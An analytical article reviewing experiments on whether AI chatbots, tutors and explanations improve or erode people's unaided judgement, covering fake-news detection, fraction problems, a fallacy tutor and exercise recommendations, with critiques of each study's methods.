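Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But on the new items at the end of each session, people were 15.3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline was on fake items.

The 15.3-point fall doesn't show how much damage using AI did, because both scores were measured right after a conversation with the chatbot, and no group did the same task for a month without one. By the third 40-minute session, people may have been bored or in a hurry to finish. Rani and colleagues also measured accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day. That score fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. If people had lost the ability to spot fake news, the loss should have appeared at the start of the session as well as at the end.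 Rani and colleagues therefore suggest that part of the decline came from fatigue or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot.

The start-of-session scores are better evidence that people learned little. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a month of help is unlikely to have taught them much. Yet 18 of the 67 began as sceptics and came to believe that the chatbot was teaching them. One said in the final week that they had learned from it to cross-check several credible sources, which is good advice but can't be used when judging a headline and picture without searching.

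### Did guiding questions help?

The chatbot's job was to persuade, but it also asked questions, and Rani and colleagues looked for signs that the questions helped. They used a language model to label each conversation, for example by whether the chatbot asked guiding questions or gave the answer at the start, and correlated these labels with people's accuracy on fake items.

| What the chatbot did | Accuracy before using it | Accuracy while using it | Accuracy afterwards, on new items |
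|---|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | 0.46 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Asked how confident the person was | – | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | – | −0.56 | −0.24 |
| Gave away the answer at the start | −0.31 | – | – |

In the first row, guiding questions went with slightly worse performance during the conversation and better performance without the chatbot, as supporters of questions would predict. The next two rows are less encouraging, since asking people how confident they are is also a way of questioning them.

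These figures don't show that questions teach, because people were not randomly assigned to receive guiding questions and the chatbot adapted to what they said. When someone had wrongly judged a fake item to be real, the chatbot was supposed to change their mind, which favored supplying the answer and the facts. When someone had already judged the item correctly, there was less to correct and more room for questions. Good judges would then receive more questions and poor judges more answers, even if neither affected learning. This could explain both the 0.46 and the −0.31. It would also explain why the strongest correlation is with accuracy *before* each session's conversation, which in the first session was before the chatbot had asked any questions.

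Rani and colleagues may also have tested as many as 72 correlations, since they examined accuracy at three points and mention 24 features in one place and 21 in another. Three or four of 72 would look statistically significant by chance. The correlation of 0.46 (p = 0.001) is unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation of 0.29 (p = 0.047), which matters most for learning, easily could be.

The comparison is also uneven. The paper's percentages imply 48 observations, and guiding questions were present in 40 of them, so both correlations depend heavily on the other eight. Researchers could test whether the questions helped by having the same chatbot ask guiding questions of a randomly chosen half of the participants and give the other half the same information as statements.

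### Practice with answers and practice with hints

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI help can leave people worse off. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems, and some had a chatbot in a sidebar that already had every solution. In the third, they answered reading questions. After ten to fifteen minutes at most, the chatbot disappeared without warning and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and Liu and colleagues used skipping to measure persistence.

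| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved fewer problems in all three experiments. The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers, so more weak solvers stayed in their group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

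The loss of persistence is less certain. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments, but not in the second, which was the largest. Participants also earned the same whether they tried or not, so they may have skipped because they had got used to an easy task and resented a harder one. A student with an exam to pass might behave differently.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the ordinary chatbot, which allows a rough comparison between full answers and hints. They did not test a chatbot that asked questions.

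| Group in the second experiment | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but said they did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

Hint users did much better than answer users, and the groups had scored about the same on the earlier test. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the last row, people who ignored the chatbot had a solve rate 12 percentage points higher than people who never had one, though they got no more help. That gap must have come from differences between the people, or from chance in a small group. The hint users may also have been more determined than the answer users to begin with.

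Even taken at face value, the figures suggest that hints can be harmless but not that they build skill, since hint users did about as well as people who had practised without AI. Liu and colleagues call it an open question whether a Socratic AI could keep the benefits of help without making people less persistent. They also expect such designs to be a "band-aid" as long as people can get the answer from another AI.

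How people talk to an AI may also affect how well they do later without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had people play out positions from Connect Four or Othello with an AI coach, and then play similar positions alone. People who thought aloud more to the coach tended to play better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked more for the solution tended to play worse (−0.22). This agrees with the research on self-explanation, though the first correlation may partly reflect that people who understand a position have more to say about it.

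The results for the coach's messages are less favorable to questions. Later play was better when the coach had explained the current position (0.23) and worse when it had supplied the next move (−0.24). An explanation of the position is a statement rather than a question, but it still leaves the player to work out the move. In the nutrition experiments, a reason without a verdict similarly left people to choose between two meals.

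### A tutor for spotting fallacies

If questions do teach, the effect should be clearest in a system built for teaching. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes LFTutor, a tutor that discusses flawed political arguments with people who think the arguments are sound. One such argument might be that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals.

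LFTutor looks for the first weak point in each reply, starting with any confusion about the flaw, which it clears up. If the person has given no evidence, it asks for some. If they have given evidence but not linked it to the conclusion, it asks about the assumption, here that a friend's misconduct reflects on the candidate. It refutes the argument only when all the parts are in place. A second language model checks that each response follows the chosen strategy.

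Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with an ordinary chatbot told to act as an educator. They first had language models play the students and used another language model to check the conversations for eight faults, such as wandering off the topic or giving in to a bad argument. LFTutor avoided these faults 85% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the ordinary chatbot. When the researchers gave the ordinary chatbot a list of the faults to avoid, it reached 62%. Twenty people then debated with LFTutor and with the ordinary chatbot without the list. They rated LFTutor more helpful for understanding fallacies, at 4.15 out of 5 compared with 3.35.

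These tests measure how the tutor behaves and how much people like it. Nobody judged a new argument afterwards, so it is unknown whether people learned to spot fallacies. The scoring also favours LFTutor, which is explicitly instructed to ask for evidence and to refute the student, because failing to do these things accounts for two of the eight faults. Another fault is the tutor changing its position, which makes sense only if the tutor is right that the argument is flawed. A tutor with a perfect score would also keep its position when a student was correctly defending a sound argument.

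A before-and-after test would not be hard to add. Participants could sort a set of arguments into sound and flawed before their session, then sort a different set a few days later. LFTutor explains and refutes as well as asking questions, so the comparison group would need a tutor that made the same points without the questions.

### Statements that improved a skill

The best evidence that an AI system can improve people's unaided decisions comes from the 628-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which compared different kinds of explanation, all given as statements rather than questions. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. They made five choices alone, then 14 with an AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone.

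One of the fictional people, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A "unilateral" explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, such as its moderate intensity and indoor setting. A "contrastive" explanation says that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that this may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. The researchers identified this alternative by training a model on choices that other people had made without help.

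| What people saw during practice | Correct with AI | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 58% | 39% |
| AI's choice against a likely mistake | 56% | 47% |
| AI's choice against a random alternative | – | 41% |
| AI's choice against the person's own first answer | 57% | 43% |

After adjusting for how well people did at the start, those given explanations that addressed a likely mistake scored eight percentage points higher on unaided choices than those given ordinary reasons. That is about 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, and the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy during practice was about the same. So people can learn from a stated explanation, even when the AI's verdict is shown, if it tells them where their own thinking would have gone wrong.

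Having people answer first did not improve on this. In the last row, the AI responded to each person's actual choice, which should have made its explanation more relevant than one aimed at a typical mistake. Those participants scored 43% when working alone, which was not reliably different from the scores of the two most similar groups, 39% with ordinary reasons and 47% with a predicted mistake. They also felt less competent and less in control, possibly because the AI kept correcting them.

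It is less certain that predicting the mistake caused the benefit. The advantage over a random alternative was six points (p = 0.09), so part of the benefit may have come from seeing any two options side by side. Participants may also have learned facts about seven exercises rather than a better way of deciding, and Buçinca and colleagues tested them only minutes later. In Jaidka and colleagues' experiment, an early advantage had disappeared after a week.

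The skill people gained also didn't protect them from the AI's mistakes while they were using it. They accepted 58% of its wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation. In those cases, people with AI help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. A system could therefore train a hospital's doctors well and still often mislead them when it makes a mistake.

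The AI could phrase the same contrast as a question: "Resistance training builds more muscle, but what would it do for Natalie's flexibility?" Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether people would learn more from answering this question than from reading the statement.

### When people get used to the questions

Any benefit from questions might also fade with use. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested reflection prompts in single sessions, when the prompts are new. People who see the same warning every day learn to dismiss it. A doctor who has answered "What else could explain these symptoms?" 500 times may likewise start answering without thinking.

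De Jong's second worry is that the doctor may come to reflect only when the system prompts her, even if she keeps answering its questions carefully. Her decisions would look good while she had the system, so researchers would miss the problem unless they took it away. If the hospital then changed its software, she would lose both the AI's advice and her habit of questioning it.

One remedy is to withdraw the questions gradually. Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole check once, then leaves out more of the steps on later claims, spaced over time, until the user does them all. For arguments like the Mill Road one, the AI might first ask about burglaries across the town, later ask only "What else could have caused this?", and finally ask nothing. It is hard to decide when to move on. As de Jong notes, a system that adapts to people's competence has to judge that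 competence, which takes some control away from professionals, and experts may find it tedious when a system holds back advice they could assess for themselves.

To test this idea, researchers would need people to come back weeks later. How many people they need depends on the size of the effect they hope to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting advantage as large as the one Buçinca and colleagues found minutes after practice, they would need about 130 people in each of two groups. To have the same chance of detecting an advantage as small as the chatbot's immediate effect in Jaidka and colleagues' experiment, they would need more than 1,600 in each.
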